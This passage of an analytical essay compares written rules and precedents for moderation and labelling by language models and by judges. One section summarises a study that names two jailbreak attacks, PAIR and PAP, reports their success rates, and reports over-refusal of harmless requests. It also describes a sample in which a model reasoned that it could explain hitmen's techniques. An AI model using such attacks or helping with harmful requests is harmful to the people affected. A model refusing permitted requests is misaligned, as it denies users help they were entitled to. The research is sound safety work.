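Gemini cost about 2.7 times as much with typical cases as with the policy, and GPT-5.6 Terra cost 32 times as much, at roughly 50 cents per post compared with less than 2 cents. Since neither model's F1 improved noticeably, Majumdar and colleagues conclude that written instructions are more practical for a large platform. Much of the expense comes from the pictures in the examples. A text-only forum that retrieved ten short comments per decision would pay much less, and it might not have a detailed policy to use instead.

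### Precedents that conflict with the reference decisions

The past decisions came from Bluesky's system, and the reference decisions came from the researchers. The researchers judged only 83.7% of the flagged posts unsafe, so by their standard about one in six of Bluesky's flags was a mistake. If the pool of past cases has the same error rate, a prompt with 90 randomly chosen flagged posts contains about 15 that the researchers would have called safe. A model that follows these precedents will copy the errors and score lower.

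Typical cases probably contain fewer such errors, because a post close to the average for its label is more likely to be a clear example. This could be one reason they worked better than random cases.

The clearest sign of copying comes from 27 flagged posts that Gemma called safe with the policy and unsafe with typical cases. They included mild insults such as "You're going to hell", arguments about politics and gender identity, and references to pop culture. The researchers' own labels supported the "safe" answer on 22 of them. But Bluesky had labelled all 27, so every change brought Gemma into agreement with Bluesky. If Bluesky's decisions had been the reference, all 27 changes would have counted in favour of precedents.

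The "rude" label fits this explanation too. Bluesky labeled about 111 of the flagged posts "rude". In what looks like an earlier release of the dataset, also called *ModerationBench*, the annotators gave that label to only 57 of all 1,000 posts, so they must have rejected or changed at least 54 of Bluesky's 111, nearly half. They labeled 74 posts "intolerant", which means they rejected or changed at least a third of Bluesky's labels in that category. Models given past cases also labeled harmless posts "rude" more often than anything else. But rudeness is hard to judge, and models might have overused the label even with perfect precedents.

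The researchers' labels may be wrong, because the researchers saw only the post. A Bluesky moderator who labelled a reply rude may also have read the thread, or a complaint from the person it was aimed at.

The researchers' method also favours the rules condition. They labelled posts by applying Bluesky's written definitions with extra decision rules on subjects such as figurative violence and political criticism, and the full policy prompt covers many of the same points. The Reddit study had the opposite bias, because the same moderators had supplied both the past cases and the reference decisions. A fairer test would score each answer twice, against Bluesky's decisions and against the annotators'.

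Even measured against Bluesky's decisions, using past cases would not have done best in every test. On the random posts, Bluesky labelled 3 of the 24 that the annotators called unsafe and none of the harmless ones, while Gemma with past cases flagged 70. The past cases showed Gemma what Bluesky's flagged posts look like, but they included no ordinary posts that Bluesky had left unlabelled, so Gemma could not learn from them how rarely Bluesky flags anything.

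### Agreement between models

Majumdar and colleagues used Gwet's AC1 to measure agreement on the exact label, including "no label needed". With more than two options, AC1 estimates chance agreement by adding up p(1 − p) for every option, where p is the share of ratings that option received, and dividing the sum by the number of options minus one. AC1 suits these data better than kappa because nearly every answer on the random posts is "no label needed". However, *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cautions that AC1 and kappa use different models of chance, so one can't simply replace the other.

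In their main text, the researchers report an AC1 of 0.78 with the full policy and 0.82 with typical cases, both on the flagged posts. These figures can't be compared directly to judge whether precedents help, because 0.78 is for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, while 0.82 is for Gemma 4 and Gemini. In their discussion, the researchers never compare the same pair's scores under rules and cases.

The paper's appendix on the rules condition allows an indirect comparison. It describes Gemma and Qwen3.5 as the pair that agreed most across the sets of posts and versions of the policy. If that holds for the flagged posts with the full policy, Gemma and Gemini scored at most 0.78 there, so their 0.82 with cases would be a gain of at least 0.04. With eleven options and labels spread fairly evenly, 0.78 means two models chose the same label on about 80% of posts, and 0.82 means about 84%.

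That would be a small gain, and some of it may be an artefact of refusals. With cases, Google's service refused to answer on 11.4% of the flagged posts, compared with at most 0.7% under rules. Half of the refused posts were sexual, pornographic or nude images. Gemma and Gemini often disagreed on such images under rules, with Gemma frequently choosing "sexual" or "figurative" where Gemini chose "porn". If the refused posts were left out of the comparison, agreement may have risen because fewer difficult posts remained.

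On the random posts, cases probably made the two models disagree more. With the policy, Gemma flagged 38 posts and Gemini 29, so they may have disagreed on as few as nine. With typical cases, Gemma flagged 70 and Gemini 30, so on at least 40 posts they must have disagreed about whether any label was needed. They still agreed on up to 96% of the posts, because nearly all were harmless.

The models also agreed more when given typical cases than when given either of the other two kinds. One of those was the closest precedents for each post, which in theory should leave the least room for interpretation.

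Gemma gave the same label under the policy and under typical cases on 82.4% of the flagged posts, so switching its guidance changed its labels about as often as switching to a different model did. The most common changes included 31 posts that went from "porn" to "figurative", the label for sexual cartoons and art. The researchers ran each model once per prompt, with the temperature at zero where they controlled it, so they did not measure how much the answers vary between runs.

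The researchers also gave models the full policy and asked them to quote the rules behind their decisions on the flagged posts. Gemma and Qwen3.5 quoted similar rules when they chose the same label (a rank correlation of 0.82) and less similar ones when they didn't (0.58). Each left about half of the 177 rules unquoted. On the post "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie", Gemma chose "threat" and quoted the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen3.5 chose "no label needed" and quoted the protection for provocative political opinion. The policy contains both rules but doesn't rank them.

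Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better in each such disagreement, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance (κ = 0.27). Where one model had said "rude" and the other "safe", they preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. On posts like these, F1 partly reflects whose preferences the reference decisions followed. A past ruling on a similar post could settle such a case for a model that followed it, and the post about punching Nazis would be a good test. But the researchers asked models for their grounds only when the models were given the policy, so it's unknown whether models given past decisions relied on the same grounds.

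## Longer rules, or short rules with cases

Suppose the bicycle forum replaced "No personal attacks" with several pages on what counts as one. If Ana and Ben then agreed about the brake-pad reply, the forum would need precedents less. Earlier results give some support to the idea that more detailed rules can do this. He and colleagues reduced disagreement by rewriting rules, and adding detail to Bluesky's policy raised models' F1 by up to 25%. Three studies from 2026 give the idea more support, though none was designed to compare written rules alone with a record of decisions.

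### A definition of harassment in 300 lines

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, make the most direct case for longer rules. They work at Cisco AI Defense, the AI security part of the network-equipment company Cisco, where they label conversations between people and chatbots as harassment, hate speech or non-violent crime so that developers can train and test filters. When models from two companies read the same definition and disagree about the same conversation, Berlin and Swanda conclude that the definition is incomplete and that each model has filled the gap with what it learned in training. They add text to close the gap, because a majority vote among models would hide it.

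They call the resulting document a constitution, and each category has its own. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long. Under it, a conversation counts as harassment only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. It also covers what falls inside and outside each condition and how cautious to be in doubtful cases, and it includes worked examples with reasons.

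Under this definition the brake-pad reply is probably not harassment, because it is one jibe and is not sustained, coordinated or threatening. The reply stays up even if Ana and Ben still disagree about whether it attacks the man or his advice. The forum might not like that result, because it wrote its rule to stop single jibes too.

To find gaps in the document, Berlin and Swanda have models from several companies label real conversations, then trace each disagreement to a section. An AI system drafts a change, which a person accepts, rejects or redirects. The models then label the same conversations again to check that the change worked and broke nothing else.

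### From 23 disagreements per thousand to fewer than one

For the baseline, Berlin and Swanda used their own one-paragraph definitions. The harassment definition includes threats, bullying, stalking and emotional abuse, among other things, but doesn't specify whether someone can harass a fictional character or the chatbot itself.

They tested both versions on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations that He and colleagues also used. For each category they took 200 conversations that their software had flagged and 1,000 that it had not, then weighted the results to match ordinary traffic. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which a model's judgment of the user's intent differed from that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, first with the paragraph and then with the long definition.

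| Model | Harassment | Non-violent crime | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 → 0.7 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 → 1.0 | 10.1 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 → 0.4 | 7.2 → 2.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 → 2.8 | 11.5 → 1.8 | 1.9 → 0.9 |

The headline 57-fold reduction, from 22.9 to 0.4, is for GPT-5.4 Mini on harassment. It is the largest of 30 comparisons, which include Berlin and Swanda's scores for whether harmful content appeared in the conversation. The median reduction is about fivefold. The smallest, for Gemini on hateful content, is from 2.5 to 1.7, which is within the margin of error.

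Most of the 57-fold improvement came from clean conversations that a model had flagged because it read the paragraph-long definition too broadly. Berlin and Swanda put the share of harassment in ordinary traffic at 0.88%, so a disagreement about one of the 200 suspected conversations adds about 0.04 to the rate per 1,000, and a disagreement about one of the 1,000 clean ones adds about 1. With the long definition the rate was 0.4, so GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus can't have disagreed about any clean conversation. They disagreed about roughly nine suspected ones. With the paragraph, disagreements about all 200 suspected conversations would have added only 8.8, so at least 15 disagreements, and probably more, were about clean ones. This fits Berlin and Swanda's explanation that the long definitions explicitly exclude things like fiction without a real target and anger at the chatbot.

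For a company that has to keep false alarms rare, that is a large practical gain. But when few conversations are harassment, a low rate of disagreement per 1,000 conversations can make models look more consistent than they are, because two models that never flagged anything would never disagree. The long definition also requires every condition to be unambiguously met before a model flags harassment. In one of Berlin and Swanda's samples, as few as 16 conversations counted as harassment under it. If that was the WildChat sample, nine disagreements is a lot. They don't report kappa or AC1, which would have accounted for how rare harassment was.

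The models also labelled each conversation only once per definition, so the experiment did not measure stability between runs. Berlin and Swanda argue that a model can't vary between runs more than the models vary among themselves. This holds on average. If one model flags a conversation with probability p and another with probability q, they disagree with probability p + q − 2pq. Two independent runs of the first model disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). The probability that the models disagree exceeds the average of these two probabilities by (p − q)², which is never negative. Low disagreement between models is therefore indirect evidence of stability. The experiments with precedents have not provided this evidence.

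Models can also agree closely with each other while missing much of what people would call harassment. Berlin and Swanda had four people label 392 requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used to test chatbots. Measured against those labels, the first long definition of harassment had an F1 of 0.47 and missed 65% of the requests that people called harassment. Most of the misses were requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians, because that version excluded political criticism. Narrow revisions raised F1 to 0.65, but the definition still missed 48%.

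### People reading the same long definitions

The people who labelled HarmBench had the full long definitions, so Berlin and Swanda could compare them with models reading the same text. They counted how often three annotators disagreed about the user's intent, and did the same for GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The approximate counts below are converted from their rates.

| Category | Three people not unanimous, of 392 | Three models not unanimous, of 392 |
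|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 17 | 15 |
| Non-violent crime | 118 | 33 |
| Hate speech | 9 | 5 |

The models were more unanimous in every category, but on harassment the difference is only two requests. The big gap is on non-violent crime, and HarmBench's many requests to copy protected works may account for most of it. Berlin and Swanda describe about 100 cases like "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?", which only one of the four annotators flagged, although the definition lists piracy. If that annotator was among the three in the comparison, these requests alone would explain most of the 118.

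Berlin and Swanda also read the 91 cases in which most of the people judged intent differently from most of the models. Annotators had often stopped after assigning a request to one category, even though several could apply. They had also reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the conditions. The researchers conclude that models follow the written text more closely than people do. This is plausible, but the researchers both wrote the definitions and judged who had followed them.

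They attribute the difference to memory. An annotator can't remember hundreds of lines for every category, so they fall back on intuition, and they would need retraining whenever the text changed. A model rereads the whole document each time. Small models also fall back on shortcuts. In 93% of the cases where GPT-5.4 Nano and Opus disagreed, Nano had flagged the conversation and Opus had not, typically because Nano matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exclusions after it.

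If they are right about memory, long rules replace precedents much better for a capable model than for a volunteer moderator. Reading precedents tires people too, but a moderator needs only the few old comments that resemble the new one, whereas any line of a 300-line definition might apply.

### Rulings inside the rules

Even with the long definitions, the three strongest models disagreed 191 times on WildChat, counting intent and content separately. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample of these disputes by hand and judged most of them ambiguous. The models typically cited real but different provisions of the same document, as Gemma and Qwen did with the Bluesky post about punching Nazis. Over 30 disputes concerned roleplay directed at real people, and over 20 concerned slurs quoted for educational purposes.

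Some of these disputes arise because readers differ in how suspicious they are of the user. The definitions set a level of caution, such as "high" or "moderate", but two models given the same level still resolved doubtful cases differently. Berlin and Swanda leave to future work the problem of stating the level so that all readers apply it the same way.

For the rest, they use targeted rulings. Each long definition has a section of edge cases, and every disagreement they investigate becomes a permanent entry there, which is close to a system of precedent. For example, the definition of non-violent crime lists "How do people pirate software?" as a mere request for information. When a WildChat user asked how people smoke methamphetamine, Opus classified this as a request for information too, while GPT-5.4 classified it as help with drug use. Berlin and Swanda call the case ambiguous because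 the drug is more serious than pirated software. In legal terms, the models disagreed about whether to distinguish the new question from the earlier case.

These rulings differ from the precedents in Chen and Zhang's experiments in ways that should help. Each comes with a reason, as court rulings usually do. The model sees the same rulings for every new case, rather than whichever ones a similarity search returns. A person also decides whether each ruling fits the others, because a minority of the proposed changes conflicted with earlier ones. The rulings are also less binding, since the model reads them but still makes its own decision.

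The study therefore can't show that rules work without cases. It compared a short definition without decided cases with a long one that had many, and Berlin and Swanda did not test which parts of the long one helped. They keep the documents private because the descriptions of harmful behaviour in them could be misused, so outsiders can't run that test either.

### Guidelines that professionals still read differently

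Berlin and Swanda treat disagreement as a sign that a rule needs more work. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), Ke, Wang and colleagues, from Ant Group and the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, think some disagreement remains even with careful rules because more than one answer is reasonable. They built a benchmark of seven labelling tasks with 1,500 items each. None of the tasks involves content moderation or moral fault, but all have detailed guidelines adapted from commercial use.

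The annotators were professionals with at least two years' experience. For each task, ten of them first labelled about 50 items and raised questions. The researchers answered the questions and revised the guidelines. Five annotators then labelled every item independently. The table covers the six tasks for which Ke and colleagues could calculate Fleiss' kappa.

| Task | Options | Guideline length (characters) | κ among people | Items on which at least 4 of 5 agreed |
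|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of purchase on a bill | 31 | 9,236 | 0.84 | 86% |
| Type of image in online shopping | 24 | 7,668 | 0.81 | 83% |
| How identifiable an image is | 3 | 12,487 | 0.59 | 62% |
| Whether an image fits a text | 3 | 3,907 | 0.56 | 90% |
| Topic of a social-media text | 15 | 27,529 | 0.45 | 45% |
| Whether a medical text is private | 2 | 4,499 | 0.39 | 80% |

The task with the longest guidelines had the lowest share of near-unanimous items. Length didn't necessarily cause the disagreement, since a hard task probably needs longer guidelines. But even with 27,000 characters of guidelines and a round of clarification, five trained people were divided on more than half of the items. The low kappa for medical privacy is less worrying, because four out of five annotators agreed on 80% of items. Most texts there probably belong to one class, which lowers kappa.

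One item was a payment to the "Leisure Tea House". The guidelines put drinks under food and dining, and bars and card rooms under culture and leisure. Three annotators chose food and two chose leisure. Berlin and Swanda would presumably add a line saying where tea houses belong. Ke and colleagues would rather keep all five answers as a record of a real ambiguity.

Ke and colleagues argue that unclear guidelines can't be the main cause of the remaining disagreement, because the five annotators gave five different answers on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, since five different answers are impossible on the three of the seven tasks that have only two or three options. A vague guideline is also more likely to split people between two plausible options, as with the tea house, than to scatter their answers at random. A better test would compare agreement before and after the revision,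 which they do not report.

### Rules that a model draws from past cases

Ke and colleagues also built a system that turns past cases into rules. It has three model annotators and a fourth model that chooses between their answers. When the system gets a training item wrong, it finds two similar items that it got right and asks a model what distinguishes them. The answer becomes a rule with a stated purpose and scope. The system merges similar rules and keeps only those that more than one error supports. To label a new item, it retrieves similar past cases and the rules that came from them.

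In one bill, the merchant was a convenience store but the title was "Personal Transfer Receipt". All five people labelled it daily necessities. A system given only the guidelines relied on the word "transfer" and labelled it a money transfer. The full system had learned to give the merchant's name priority over the payment description when the name shows what the business sells, so it also chose daily necessities.

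Ke and colleagues count an answer as correct if at least two of the five people chose it. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven tasks. The models were DeepSeek-V3.1 for text and Qwen3-VL for images.

| What the model had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, guidelines only | 59.9% |
| One model, guidelines and similar past cases | 67.6% |
| One model, best automatic rewriting of the instructions | 69.8% |
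| Four models, guidelines only | 65.4% |
| Four models, guidelines and similar past cases | 68.3% |
| Four models, guidelines, past cases and rules drawn from them | 74.7% |

In the second row, the model kept its rules and also got cases, a comparison that Chen and Zhang's experiments lacked. Cases raised a single model's accuracy by 7.6 points. Accuracy rose by 9 to 15 points on five tasks but fell slightly on medical privacy and on matching images to text, where it was already near 90% and cases could add little. With four models, the gain from cases shrank to 2.9 points, which suggests that checking by other models fixes some of the same mistakes.

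The experiment in the third row comes closest to comparing rules with cases that carry the same information. The rewriting programs improve the instructions using errors on labelled examples. If the retrieved cases came from the same 200 examples per task, as they probably did, one model got the lessons as rules and another got the cases themselves. The rules scored 2.2 points higher on average, but only because they were 20 points ahead on one task, judging how identifiable an image is. Retrieved cases did better on four of the seven tasks, including by 5 points on the topics of social-media texts, which had the longest guidelines. Neither form was clearly better, and using both gave the best results.

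Ke and colleagues tested how much the rules drawn from cases contributed by removing them and keeping the rest of the system. Average accuracy on the four text tasks fell from 71.8% to 68.1%, with drops of 5 points on bills and 6.5 points on social-media topics. Removing the retrieved cases but keeping the rules lowered average accuracy by 2.2 points. Nearly all of that loss came from medical-term extraction, and accuracy on bills rose slightly. Once a system has drawn good rules from its cases, the cases themselves may add little in tasks with clear categories.

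The effect on kappa looks much smaller. Ke and colleagues report a fall from 0.614 to 0.602 when they removed the rules. These figures are averages that include an F1 score, not a kappa, for the medical extraction task. The figures also understate the effect, because they calculate kappa with the model as a sixth rater alongside the five people. Ten of the 15 pairs of raters are therefore two people, whose agreement no change to the model can affect. If chance agreement stays about the same, the kappa between the model and the people changes by three times as much as the reported figure. The drop is then about 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06 on the three tasks scored with kappa, in line with the loss of accuracy.

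The benefit was largest on the hardest items, as one would expect from Hart's account. When no more than two of the five people had chosen the same label, the full system was nearly 8 points more accurate than four models given only the guidelines.

However, this scoring does not reward equal treatment. Because both answers about the tea house count as correct, a model could file one tea house under food and the next under leisure without lowering its score, although a person checking their spending would find that annoying. The study measures accuracy and agreement with people, not whether models agree with one another or treat like cases alike.

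### Training on long codes or on cases

In the studies described so far, the model reads its guidance each time it decides. A developer can also train a model on the guidance so that it no longer needs the text. OpenAI does this with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether smaller open models learn better from a long code or from a short code with illustrative cases. It measures how often the models help with harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones.

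The long code has objectives, rules for twelve kinds of hazard, default behaviours and instructions on style. The short code has general principles, such as respect for social norms and the law, with cases that show correct and incorrect behaviour. Despite the title, these cases are not precedents, because nobody had decided them for real users or on behalf of a community.

Jin and colleagues first put each kind of guidance in the prompt and sent the models 313 harmful requests. The models refused nearly all of the undisguised requests. The researchers then used two attacks. In PAIR, another model keeps rewriting a request until the target model complies. PAP uses a persuasive message that misrepresents the request's purpose. The table gives the share of requests on which PAIR succeeded, and its last two rows cover models that Jin and colleagues trained on the guidance.

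| Model | No added guidance | Long code | Short code with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, guidance in prompt | 44% | 78% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B, guidance in prompt | 34% | 59% | 55% |
| Deepthought 8B, guidance in prompt | 84% | 56% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B, after training | 44% | 38% | 30% |
| Deepthought 8B, after training | 84% | 80% | 79% |

The short code with cases did better than the long code in every row, and the same holds for PAP. But the Llama models were safest against PAIR with no added guidance in the prompt. Telling them to reason about safety made them less safe, and adding cases reduced that effect somewhat.

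In a sample answer about the techniques of professional hitmen, Llama 3 8B with the long code reasoned that the request broke none of the rules and that it would give an "informative and educational" answer. The long code permits educational discussion and instructs the model to assume good intentions and be thorough. With the short prompt, whose printed instructions contain no such permissions, the model refused. The short prompt may therefore do better because it lacks these permissions, not because of its cases or length.

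Jin and colleagues trained the models on 500 harmful requests, with reasoned answers that the models themselves had produced under each kind of guidance. The two sets of answers again differed in more than the guidance. For the long code, another model, GPT-4o, removed poor reasoning and any answer that helped with the request. The answers under the short code included some plain refusals without reasoning and some that went along with the request. Those refusals may account for some of the advantage of cases, because training only on plain refusals protected Deepthought far better than either code did, cutting PAIR's success rate to 51%.

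The gap after training is also small in some cases. For Deepthought against PAIR, it is 1.3 points, or four requests out of 313. Against PAP it is larger, at 31% versus 40%.

To measure how much helpfulness ordinary users lose, Jin and colleagues used 250 harmless requests that may sound alarming, such as a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company. Putting the long code in the prompt made all three models clearly less helpful on these requests. Training reduced helpfulness less, and Jin and colleagues found a smaller reduction after training on cases than after training on the long code. Training on cases still lowered the share of these requests that Llama answered from 88.0% to 85.2%, which is seven more refusals out of 250. Deepthought's share fell from 88.8% to 86.6%, which is about five more refusals.

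They then developed a method that gives the model no reward for a bare refusal of a harmful request, a full reward for a refusal with reasons, and a penalty for helping. With the short code and cases, this cut PAIR's success on Llama to 20% and raised the share of harmless requests Llama answered to 89.1%. For Deepthought the figures were 76% and 91.2%. These are the study's best results for models that still answer harmless requests. However, Jin and colleagues did not apply the same rewards to a model reasoning from the long code, so the comparison shows that the method works but does not establish that the cases are the reason.

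The experiment will be difficult to repeat for now because the prompt printed in the paper has only a placeholder where the cases go, and Jin and colleagues had not put code or data in their public repository by August 2026.

Their findings conflict less with Berlin and Swanda's than they seem to. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and GPT-5.4 Nano, the weakest of OpenAI's models in the Cisco test, also had trouble with exceptions in long text. Larger models handled the same text well, and so did gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a small model that OpenAI built to read a policy and apply it. A short code with cases may mainly help models that can't yet follow a long one. If so, the advantage will shrink as models improve.

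### Gaps on which every model agrees

The best argument for fuller rules is that people can write almost any lesson from a precedent as a rule. A capable model can then apply that rule to every new case, without a search that might return the wrong precedents. One person can also delete a mistaken rule, whereas a mistaken decision stays in the archive and searches keep returning it.

But someone has to find out which sentence is missing. Berlin and Swanda look for gaps by finding where models disagree, so they miss a gap when all the models give the same wrong answer. If ten models apply the bicycle forum's rules to a helmet joke that its moderators would remove but no rule mentions, all ten will probably keep it. Because they agree, nobody investigates, and the gap stays in the definition, however long it is. Berlin and Swanda accept that their method may miss rare edge cases and that models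 can share biases.

Someone could find the gap at once by running the models on old comments and reading where their answers differ from the forum's past decisions. Ke and colleagues' system works this way, writing a rule when its answer differs from what people chose. The forum therefore needs its archive to write the rules and to check them when norms change, even if no moderator or model consults it for ordinary decisions.

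Writing the sentence also requires agreement on a principle, which Sunstein thought people didn't need to decide a case. At Cisco, a reviewer can close a matter by approving a ruling. The forum's moderators may all want to remove a helmet joke, one because it mocks injured riders and another because he has read it many times. They agree on the decision, but to write the sentence they would have to choose between "no jokes about injuries" and "no stale jokes", which would lead to different decisions on the next comment.

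## Professional judges and GPT-4o given the same precedents

A precedent can make decisions more consistent only if it changes some of them. Chen and Zhang's binding vote gave people no choice, but judges decide for themselves whether a precedent governs a case. To measure how much precedent affects judges' decisions, Holger Spamann of Harvard Law School and Lars Klöhn of Humboldt University in Berlin gave judges the same appeal with different precedents. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago later gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

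These experiments are about legal appeals, not moderation or everyday moral judgment. The judges had briefs from both sides and most of an hour to make one decision, while a moderator may have seconds. The results are still useful here because they show what trained people do with a precedent they can set aside.

### One appeal with two things changed

The appeal is a lightly fictionalised case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried war crimes from the wars of the 1990s. A general, the most senior officer in his country's army, had arranged for ammunition, fuel and officers to go to an allied armed group in Bosnia, knowing that the group was killing civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting the group's crimes and sentenced him to 27 years. The facts are agreed, and the appeal depends on one legal question. If aiding and abetting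 requires help "specifically directed" at a crime, he must go free. If it only requires that his help had a substantial effect and that he knew about the crimes, the conviction stands.

Spamann and Klöhn first varied the precedent. Some judges received *Vasiljević*, which favours the general because the tribunal's appeals chamber described an aider and abettor as someone whose acts are specifically directed to assist a particular crime. Others received *Šainović*, which favours the prosecution because the same chamber, after a long review of the case law, concluded that specific direction is not required.

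The researchers also varied the defendant, a general. Ante Horvat is a Croat who regrets the bloodshed and has joined a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković is a Serb nationalist who told the trial court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. These details might affect a sentence but have no bearing on whether either man committed a crime. Each judge got one of the four combinations of precedent and defendant, so the researchers could measure the effects of both.

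Neither precedent bound the judges. In both earlier cases the accused had helped soldiers of his own army, not a separate force abroad, so a judge could treat the new case as different. The remarks about specific direction were also arguably dicta, statements that a court did not need to make to decide its case and that later courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow. Spamann and Klöhn asked law professors what to expect, and they predicted that the precedent would affect the judges more than the defendant's character would.

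### Thirty-two federal judges

Contrary to what the professors expected, Spamann and Klöhn report in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016) that the precedent had no detectable effect on 32 US federal judges, but the judges upheld one man's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's.

The study's *Online Appendix* reproduces every judge's vote and written reasons, so readers can check the comparison judge by judge. Three judges seem to have pressed the wrong button, because their written reasons support the opposite result. The last column of the table corrects those votes.

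| Defendant | Side the precedent favours | Judges | Upheld the conviction | Upheld, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Defendant | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Prosecution | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Defendant | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Prosecution | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In the data as entered, the judges upheld Horvat's conviction 7 times out of 17 and Vuković's 13 times out of 15. The correction narrows the gap from 45 percentage points to 40, but a gap that large would still rarely arise by chance (p is about 0.02 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). Judges upheld 9 of 14 convictions (64%) when given the precedent that favoured the defendant and 11 of 18 (61%) when given the one that favoured the prosecution. This small difference is in the opposite direction from the one expected if judges followed the precedents.

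Part of the reason may be that random assignment happened to give the sympathetic defendant to 11 of the 18 judges who read *Šainović*. If we compare only judges who had the same defendant and average the two comparisons, the estimated effect of precedent is about 6 points in the expected direction with the votes as entered, and about 4 points in the opposite direction with the corrected votes. The estimate is therefore near zero, and a handful of votes can change it.

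With so few judges, "no detectable effect" is a weak finding. The 95% confidence interval for the raw difference runs from about 37 points in the wrong direction to about 30 in the right one, so *Šainović* could have changed the vote of nearly one judge in three without the experiment detecting it. A sample this small reliably detects only differences of nearly 50 points or more. The 45-point gap between the defendants is probably an overestimate, because only an unusually big difference reaches significance in a small experiment. The prosecution's brief in the *Šainović* version also said in one place that the decision "required" specific direction when it should have said "rejected", although no judge's reasons suggest that this misled anyone.

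The judges also often disagreed with each other. Two judges given identical papers reached the same decision a little less than half the time when the defendant was Horvat, and at least three quarters of the time when it was Vuković. Every judge had a precedent, so the experiment can't show whether they would have agreed less without one.

### What the judges wrote

Twenty of the 32 judges discussed the precedent in their reasons. Ten followed it and ten did not.

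Nine judges discussed *Vasiljević*, and seven of them declined to follow it, mostly because the tribunal had been defining a different offence and had mentioned aiding and abetting only for contrast. This is ordinary legal reasoning, and the prosecution's brief had suggested it. Eight of the eleven judges who discussed *Šainović* followed it, as one would expect with a decision that discusses the exact question at length.

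The three judges who did not follow *Šainović* all had the sympathetic defendant, Horvat. One thought the law was still unsettled and feared making it a crime to wage war at all. Another thought earlier decisions had assumed specific direction without naming it, and the third thought Horvat's help was too remote from the killings. Each of these arguments applied equally to Vuković, yet all five judges who discussed *Šainović* in his case followed it. The numbers are too small to prove that sympathy for Horvat made judges more willing to distinguish the precedent, but a hidden bias would produce this pattern.

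Spamann and Klöhn note that the judges ignored the defendants' characters in their written reasons. This is very nearly true, though one judge, who upheld Horvat's conviction, dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over." A reader would conclude from the reasons that law and policy had decided the appeal. This is discouraging for a forum that hopes to make moderation accountable by having moderators cite past cases, because the precedent a moderator cites may not be the real reason for the decision.

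### A precedent on identical facts

Spamann, Klöhn and six co-authors then gave the appeal to judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India. *Judges in the Lab* (2021) reports the results. An earlier version, *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (2020), also includes the full methods. The 299 judges include 29 of the Americans from 2016, so the larger study extends the first and is not an independent check on it.

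Since the two precedents had made no difference in the United States, the researchers added a much stronger one. They had taken the facts of the appeal from the real trial of General Momčilo Perišić, whom the tribunal acquitted in 2013 because he had not specifically directed his help at the crimes. They changed the names in the acquittal judgment and gave it to some judges as a precedent. It had the same facts and decided the same question, so following it meant reversing the conviction.

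Few judges reversed the conviction when the precedent required it. Judges with the disguised acquittal upheld the conviction only 6 percentage points less often than judges with *Šainović*, and judges with *Vasiljević* 5 points less often. Since 81% of all the judges upheld it, roughly 78% of those whose precedent required reversal must have upheld it too. The gap between the two defendants was 9 points. None of the three differences was statistically significant (p = 0.16, 0.19 and 0.06).

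The researchers stress that precedent had the smallest effect of everything they varied. When judges went on to choose a prison term, those who saw a legally irrelevant example of 40 years tended to set longer sentences than those who saw one of 10 years. But much of the 9-point gap between defendants comes from the American judges. If their gap was about 40 points, by rough arithmetic the gap among the other 270 judges was about 6 points, and the effect of precedent among them was 7 or 8. Outside the United States, then, the defendant and precedent seem to have had similar, small effects.

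The sample was large enough to rule out a dominant effect of precedent, but not a substantial one. For the disguised acquittal against *Šainović*, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (the odds of upholding with *Šainović* divided by the odds with the acquittal) runs from 0.7 to 4.0. If 84% of judges upheld the conviction with *Šainović*, an odds ratio of 4 would mean that 57% did with the acquittal. Spamann and colleagues call the upper bound small, but that is a drop of 27 points. The interval is wide partly because the computer assigned the acquittal to only about one in five judges outside the United States. Judges also upheld the conviction so often that *Šainović* had less room to raise the rate. The researchers had hoped for a closer case and suspect that the gravity of the crimes impressed the judges.

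Precedent also did not matter more to judges from countries where it formally binds. American judges spent a larger share of their time reading the precedent than judges in all but one other country, yet they upheld the conviction more often with *Vasiljević* than with *Šainović*. All the Indian judges who had the disguised acquittal upheld the conviction. Only the Chinese judges' decisions shifted with the precedent, and one positive result among seven countries could be luck. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) analyses these judges separately.

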